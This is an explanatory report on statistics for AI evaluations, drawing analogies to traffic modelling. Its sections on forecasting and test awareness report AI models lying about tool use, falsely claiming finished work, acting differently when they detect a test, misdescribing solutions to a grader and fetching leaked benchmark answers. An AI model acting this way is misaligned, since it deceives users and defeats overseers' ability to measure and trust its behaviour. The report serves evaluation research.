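For AI products, developers can compare their forecasts with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series:

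1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The rate for each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

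The group analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 for an older test made up of prompts that had previously caused trouble. Forecasting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method beat the simple assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories, and by the group's planned statistical test it was no better overall. It did better on categories where the rate had changed substantially, beating that assumption in 8 of 11.

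The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues then separated errors due to the conversations, which are like travel demand, from errors due to the software that generates the new replies, which is like the simulator. To test the software alone, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release, so that the conversations were the right ones, and compared the result with what the released model had done. Most of the largest errors came from the software. With perfect software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

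This check is still weaker than a traffic count, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the record of real use. If the grader misses half of all lies about tool use, the forecast and recorded rates will both be half as high as they should be, and the forecast will look accurate.

Outside evaluators do not have a company's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the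 sample contains little that resembles a long agent task.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six OpenAI models studied made the right decision less often in the tests. A traffic engineer who found such a gap would recalibrate the simulation. OpenAI did something similar after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause that model's internal use. It built new tests from the recorded failures, and improvements on those tests carried over to real use.

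AI evaluators can therefore check their results against actual use, as transport modellers check theirs against actual traffic, but this works mainly for developers with records of use and for behaviour that is already common enough to count. A new ability has no record of use, just as a planned toll road has no traffic counts.

### Averages and rare failures

The transport formulas calculate how many runs are needed to estimate an average. They fail when the evaluator is looking for an event that has not yet occurred in any run. If an agent never leaks a password in four test runs, the mean and standard deviation of its leak rate are both zero, so the US federal formula divides zero by zero.

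What can an evaluator conclude from a series of clean trials? If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

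| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 283,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Nine runs were enough to estimate the average commute in Alligator City to within 5%, but an AI agent that completes nine runs without a failure could still fail in more than a quarter of all uses. That rate is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero.

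The limits also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and failure depends entirely on the scenario, the repeat runs add no information and the limit is about 10% rather than 1%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles.

Even a failure rate of one in a million matters for a widely used model. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would average one failure a day, with a 63% chance of at least one each day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure.

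Angell and colleagues showed that checking only a model's most likely answer can greatly understate how many requests it may answer harmfully. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, first taking only the most likely answer to each and then sampling 10,000 answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test and at least one harmful answer to 74% in the second. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

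Some of these harmful answers may be grading errors. A grader that flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests in a test of this size. But the same grader judged every model, and the much lower figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms do not explain most of the increase for Llama.

#### Making rare events common, then correcting

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that produces the rare behaviour more often, and gives each answer a weight to correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

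$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is a thousand times less likely in the original. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original is $50 \times 0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. Angell's group matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires the probabilities of whole answers from both versions, which an outside evaluator of a commercial model usually cannot get.

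#### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A different approach is to work out from a small test how bad the worst queries in a much larger set will be. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the starting point is that a query which has not yet produced a bad answer can still have a measurable probability of doing so. The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability $p$ that the model shows the behaviour, by sampling many answers or from the token probabilities.
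2. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the straight line is equivalent to

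$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the fit. For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one third. If it drops by another third with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

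Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

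The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which will not hold if attackers change their approach after seeing how the model responds. It also assumes that the ten highest probabilities show the shape of the extreme tail, but a different sample of queries could give a different line. The group only tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean forecasting six orders of magnitude beyond it.

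#### The tails that transport measures

Transport planners also care about bad days, but the days they usually measure are much less rare than an AI failure that happens once in 10 million uses. The planning time index uses the 95th-percentile travel time, which a commuter exceeds on about one working day in 20. An analyst who observes 59 independent days has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that bad. No feasible number of ordinary test runs gives the same chance of seeing the AI failure.

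The US federal practice is to model days with many incidents separately and weight them by how often they occur, and this does transfer to AI evaluation. Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the results for that selection.

Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and the model behaves well in all 10,000 risky conversations that are tested. At 95% confidence, the failure rate among risky conversations is then at most 0.03%, so they contribute at most 0.0003% to the overall rate. Establishing the same 0.0003% limit by sampling from all conversations would take a million trials without a failure. Testing only risky conversations takes fewer trials, but it depends on knowing which conversations are risky, because the sample doesn't measure failures in the other 99%.

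### Systems that react to the test

Simulated travellers in MATSim react to congestion but not to being studied, whereas an AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI believes this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Models are often good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

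In Williams and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

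The scores in EvalDetectBench and GPT-5.2's classifications come from asking a model directly, so they do not show that a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. According to Chow, DeepSeek's V4 Pro did raise it unprompted, noting in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a grader linked an internal sign of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

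A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told that it is in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when an added sentence described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used the sentence that had looked most promising in earlier work, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

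In Hsu and Arnesen's results, by contrast, models did worse in tests than in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed performance substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed it in the opposite direction. This may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, because the sentence that affected that model also hinted at the test's purpose. An evaluator cannot correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because even the direction of the effect depends on what purpose the model attributes to the test.

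More seeds do not help with this, because they only make the evaluator more certain of how the model behaves in one particular test. A thousand runs with the extra sentence would put Fable 5.2's shortcut rate at 7%, give or take 1.6 percentage points, which is far below the 34% from runs without it.

The same applies if a model exploits the grader. A closer reading of Fable 5.2's runs in peralice's environments showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. At first it had seemed to take hardly any shortcuts in most of the environments, and some of the runs the grader flagged had looked like false alarms. In another task, it did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. A grader that accepts such a solution once will probably accept it in every run.

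Models may also have access to the answers. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but people have posted some of its answers in papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and obtained the answers. A score that includes such cases partly measures something other than the ability to search.

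*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three requirements that help locate these problems. A test has to measure the intended property, which it doesn't do if the answers have leaked. It also has to resemble real use closely enough that the model can't distinguish the two. Finally, the evaluator has to claim no more than the measurements support.

When a traffic model's runs agree closely and match past data well, transport modellers can often conclude that it is a fair guide to similar conditions. Test awareness prevents AI evaluators from drawing the same conclusion. Testing in a second setup doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because if both setups look like tests, the AI model may react to both in the same way, and comparing the results wouldn't reveal the shared error.

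Two changes to the test are more useful than extra seeds. Evaluators can make the test look more like real use, as Williams and colleagues did. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of their simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Evaluators can also run the same tasks with and without a cue that reveals the test, as peralice did, and measure how much the behaviour changes. Neither change fully solves the problem, because a model might still respond to a cue that the evaluator has not noticed.

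### Models that change or disappear

A transport modeller can keep an old version of SUMO and run it again years later with the same files. But many evaluators access an AI model through its developer's servers, where the developer can change the model, its instructions or its safeguards at any time.

Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a model under evaluation can change or become unavailable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) warned that users might not notice. On 11 June, Anthropic recorded in the card's changelog that it had altered how these safeguards worked. On 12 June, access to the model was suspended after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.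 An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on language-model engineering on 10 June could have got a different result on 11 June and been unable to run the test a day or two later.

For some requests, evaluators weren't testing the model they had chosen. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains, Anthropic's coding tool could pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or have Opus 4.8 answer.

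That choice can matter more than run-to-run variance. Suppose the safeguards flag 10% of a benchmark's tasks, of which Fable 5 would have solved 80% and Opus 4.8 60%. Letting Opus 4.8 answer them lowers the overall score by 2 points, while counting the refusals as failures lowers it by 8. Either score could fairly describe the product, but neither measures Fable 5 alone.

Smaller changes may go unnoticed. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in released models, rates often varied more during one model's release than between successive models. Changes in what users asked for may explain part of this, but OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those periods. If an evaluator makes ten runs over three months, the spread in results will reflect any such changes as well as run-to-run variance. Making all ten runs in one afternoon excludes those changes, but the average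 may be out of date by the following month.

Comparisons between two hosted models are easier to protect from changes that occur during testing. If the evaluator alternates between the models, running A, then B, then A again, a temporary overload is more likely to affect both. Alternating also makes it easier to notice when one of them changes partway through.

Independent replication is harder for AI evaluations than for traffic simulations. When a second team gets a different score six months later, the cause could be its own harness or a change in the model, and the team may have no way to find out which. If the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run. Other people can still regrade saved transcripts, but this tests the grader and not the agent.

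None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. An evaluator who saves the model, the serving software and the harness can repeat the test later, much as a transport modeller can with SUMO. The small numerical differences between graphics processors remain.

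## What a report of AI evaluation results should contain

Bjarnason and colleagues note that many papers on AI evaluations report only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely include the number of runs. Some developers give more detail in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks.

### What current reports state

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 reports each coding score as the average of five trials at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling, unless noted otherwise, according to a review by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic took the rival models' scores from their developers' cards and did not rerun the evaluations. Readers therefore can't compare the models item by item, and different scaffolds may account for some of the gap in scores.

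Reasoning effort alone can change a score greatly. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode Diamond, Digital Applied reports that the new Claude models score roughly 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum. The setting is also easy to misreport. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 scored highest on another benchmark, from maximum to high.

The names of the model and the test may not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, released while OpenAI's coding tool still used older versions with the same names. OpenAI tells them apart by month of release. In September, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations in its GPT-6 Astra card and added results from the updated versions to an appendix. A reader who sees only "GPT-5.6 Sol" or the name of one of those evaluations cannot tell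 which version produced the score.

Developers also use comparisons between models to judge risk. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, partly because Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. Readers need to know the margin of error in such comparisons. In September, Anthropic cited outside tests by the evaluator METR as consistent with one of its assessments of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Such tests come closer to independent replication, especially if the outside team uses its own tasks and scaffold.

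Audits suggest that most published results come with far less detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with a few settings needed to rerun it. These were the temperature and maximum output length for most benchmarks, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for agents. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. All the agent results lacked the plan and the limits. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for a model on the same benchmark, outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none.

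The audit may make developers look somewhat worse than they are, because it draws on leaderboards and evaluation software output and could miss a setting that a developer gives only in a long PDF. It also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling variation. On a 100-item benchmark, two runs of one model can easily differ by 5 points.

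Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that used different scaffolds and gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark. After an afternoon's reading, it was still unclear which score to cite. Their paper scores twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and failures. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. One auditor did all the scoring, so the averages are rough, but checking whether a paper gives a cost figure takes little judgement.

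Repeat training is even rarer in published reports. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined 198 descriptions of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of these, 73% gave evaluation scores, but only three gave results from more than one training run. None gave a failure rate for training, so a reader would not learn of a problem like the low-scoring Greek model.

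Good reporting can be brief. *scBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse single-cell data, explains its method in two paragraphs. Each model attempts each of 394 problems three times, with the same prompt, data and harness. *scBench* averages the three results for each problem, then calculates a 95% interval across the problems. This avoids counting repeat runs as extra problems, but the interval does not separate the uncertainty due to runs from the uncertainty due to problems.

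### What the standards ask for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidelines for benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the guidelines are mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies the random sampling of answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items as separate sources of variation. The draft tells evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and to qualify their claims. It treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

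The Princeton researchers run each task five times and want repeat runs to be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its users can avoid those tasks or fix the cause. They can't do that if it fails on different tasks each time.

NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It also gives a practical reason to state whether a score describes only the benchmark's own items or items of that kind in general. NIST's *New Report* explains that the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the item results divided by $\sqrt{n}$) is valid for items of that kind in general but too large for the benchmark's own items.

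*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice, drawing on the work of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It asks outside evaluators to run several trials per item, document how many, and report standard errors or intervals. It also asks them to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. It recommends starting with small runs, comparing the results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies. The document formally excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

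To keep evaluators from tuning their prompts to the test, the Network recommends using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and only the rest for the final score. This can make results less precise. If an evaluator keeps 125 of 500 tasks for the final score, the standard error for tasks of that kind is twice what it would be with all 500. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a large benchmark can use a much smaller share for tuning.

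The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Repeat runs help only with reproducibility. A harness that deletes the model's plans threatens internal validity, because the score then partly measures the harness. A model that behaves differently in tests threatens external validity, which is whether the results hold in real use. In Reuel and colleagues' comparison, STREAM, another reporting standard, offers a partial reporting framework but no format for the records of individual runs.

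According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Bjarnason and colleagues' result for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, 63.5% ± 1.1, shows why the last detail matters. The 1.1 is the standard deviation between ten runs, while the standard error of their average is $1.1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.35 points.

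### How many runs a decision needs

Suppose an evaluator makes four runs and gets the same figures, an average of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The US road agencies' formula gives the number of runs needed for an acceptable error of $E$ points:

$$N = \left(\frac{3.182 \times 1.1}{E}\right)^2$$

| Acceptable error | Runs from the formula |
|---|---|
| 3.2 points (5% of the success rate) | 2 |
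| 1.8 points (5% of the failure rate) | 4 |
| 1 point | 13 |
| 0.5 points | 50 |

The four runs are more than enough to meet the agencies' usual 5% tolerance, but the error could still be about 3 points. A percentage tolerance also depends on the arbitrary choice of whether to report successes or failures. The agent fails 36.5% of the tasks, so an evaluator who reported failures would need twice as many runs for the same data.

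The tolerance should instead come from the decision. If a company will use the agent only if it solves at least 60% of these 500 tasks, the four runs are enough, because they give a 95% interval of about 61.7 to 65.3%. If the company requires 63%, the average is only half a point above the threshold and the formula calls for 50 runs. (With the correct $t$ for each number of runs, 8 runs are enough for a 1-point tolerance and 22 for half a point.)

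If the company cares about other tasks of this kind rather than just these 500, the interval also has to include item variance. After four runs it is then 59.7 to 67.3%, so the agent no longer clearly passes the 60% threshold. Thirteen runs would reduce the margin of error only from 3.8 to 3.7 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 3.6. A margin of 1 point would take about 8,900 different tasks, each run once. An evaluator therefore has to decide which tasks the claim covers before calculating the number of runs.

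### A template with an invented result

The template below combines these requirements. In the example, a software company is deciding whether to replace its coding agent, Birch, with a newer one, Alder. To justify the cost of switching, Alder has to solve at least 2 percentage points more tasks than Birch.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Switch if Alder solves at least 2 points more tasks of this kind than Birch |
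| System tested | October versions of both models, high reasoning effort, safeguards on, the company's own scaffold, at most 100 steps per task |
| Items and grader | 400 software repairs, none used for tuning, graded by automated tests |
| Pilot runs and tolerance | Four runs of each agent. Tolerance of 4 points, set in advance because the company expected a lead of about 6 |
| Score | Alder 58.0%, Birch 52.0% |
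| Run variance | Standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of each agent |
| Item variance | Standard error of 2.0 points for each agent |
| Paired comparison | Alder leads by 6.0 points, 95% interval 2.8 to 9.2 |
| Second implementation | Another team's scaffold, four runs of each agent: Alder leads by 1.0 point, interval −2.2 to 4.2 |
| Unexpected variance | One Alder run scored 49.0% because the test computer's disk was full. The rerun scored 58.0%. Using the faulty run instead would lower Alder's average to 55.8% |
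| Data | Result of every task in every run, transcripts, code and total cost |

The paired comparison settles the decision because its margin of error is 3.2 points, within the tolerance of 4, and the whole interval lies above the 2-point threshold. If the company had treated the two scores as independent, the interval would have run from about 0 to 12 and the decision would have been unclear. Other researchers can check the paired calculation only if the company publishes the result for each task.

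If the report gives run and item variance separately, the company can see how to reduce the uncertainty in Alder's own score. After four runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so more runs would help little.

The company expects a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, based on the task-level results. The low run was six standard deviations (9 points) below the average, which is far enough to investigate. The company could reasonably exclude it, because the problem came from the test computer, which customers will not use. If Alder's own servers had been overloaded, the run should have stayed in the average, since customers might have the same problem. In either case, the report should give the average both with and without the run.

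Whether a result needs a second implementation depends on the claim. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves across different scaffolds.

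Adding tasks does little to improve the ranking of models. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance due to lasting differences between models, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. With unlimited tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues' formula gives a reliability of

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

If the two variances are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.50 with one scaffold, however many tasks there are. With two scaffolds, the limit is 0.67. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1. The individual estimates are uncertain, because the nine benchmarks in their main dataset had only two or three scaffolds each. But the pattern is consistent with the large changes in Devstral-2's lead between nano-agent and R2E-Gym.

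The company can therefore switch to Alder based on the results from its own scaffold, which its staff will use. But it should not announce that Alder is the better model, because the results from the second scaffold did not confirm a lead.

For rare failures, the report should give an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the average. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested whether agents choose a suitable tool when others have added misleading tools to the list. They report 1,000 trials over five seeds, the spread between seeds, and an upper limit on the success rate, which was about 20% in the worst cases. An upper limit on success can show that an agent is unreliable, but a developer who wants to show that an agent is safe needs an upper limit on failures.

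### What repeat runs cost

Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt. *Behold Mythos!* gives Claude Fable 5's launch price in June 2026 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, each attempt would cost about $6 at that price. This estimate is rough because a different model would use a different number of tokens and a provider may charge less for repeated input.

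| Evaluation | Attempts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run | 500 | $3,000 |
| 500 tasks, 4 runs | 2,000 | $12,000 |
| 500 tasks, 13 runs | 6,500 | $39,000 |
| 500 tasks, 36 runs of each of two agents | 36,000 | $215,000 |

These costs are small for a leading AI company but may be too high for a university group. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi put a full run of a large agent benchmark at thousands of dollars per model, and they suspect that cost is why some papers test only part of a benchmark without saying so. Requiring 13 runs of everything could make that problem worse. The invented comparison of Alder and Birch would take 6,800 attempts, including the faulty run, and cost about $41,000. Nearly half of that money would go to the second scaffold, which the company could skip if it made no claim about the models in general.

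Running fewer tasks more times each is usually a poor way to save money. In the 63.5% example, one run of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points for tasks of this kind. Four runs of 125 tasks cost the same but give a standard error of 3.9 points. Repeating a smaller set makes sense mainly when the evaluator wants to know how consistent the agent is on particular tasks.

Evaluators can measure run variance without repeating the whole evaluation by running all 500 tasks once and then repeating a random 100 of them, which adds only 20% more task runs. In the example, the results should differ between the two runs on about 12 of the 100 repeated tasks, which is enough to estimate the standard deviation between runs to within roughly 14%.

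Choosing more varied tasks can save more. Hardy and colleagues modelled a ranking of models across different kinds of agent work. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the ranking's projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that better allocation could cut costs by up to 83%. These projections leave out the work of setting up each extra benchmark.

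Evaluators can also stop as soon as the answer is clear, provided they set the rule in advance. Running an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of independent results raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. If the company had planned to check Alder's lead after two runs and again after four, it would use 2.5% each time. With the same 6-point lead, the interval after two runs would be 1.6 to 10.4, which includes the 2-point threshold, so the company would continue. After four runs, the interval would be 2.3 to 9.7, so the company could stop.

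Many results need no repeat runs. A single run in the 63.5% example has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so one run is enough if the threshold is 50% or 75%. The evaluator can repeat only the tests with scores close to the threshold, but has to repeat those just above it as well as those just below, and average all the runs. If a developer instead reruns the test only after a failure and keeps the better score, an agent whose true score is exactly at the threshold has a 75% chance of passing, up from 50% on a single run.
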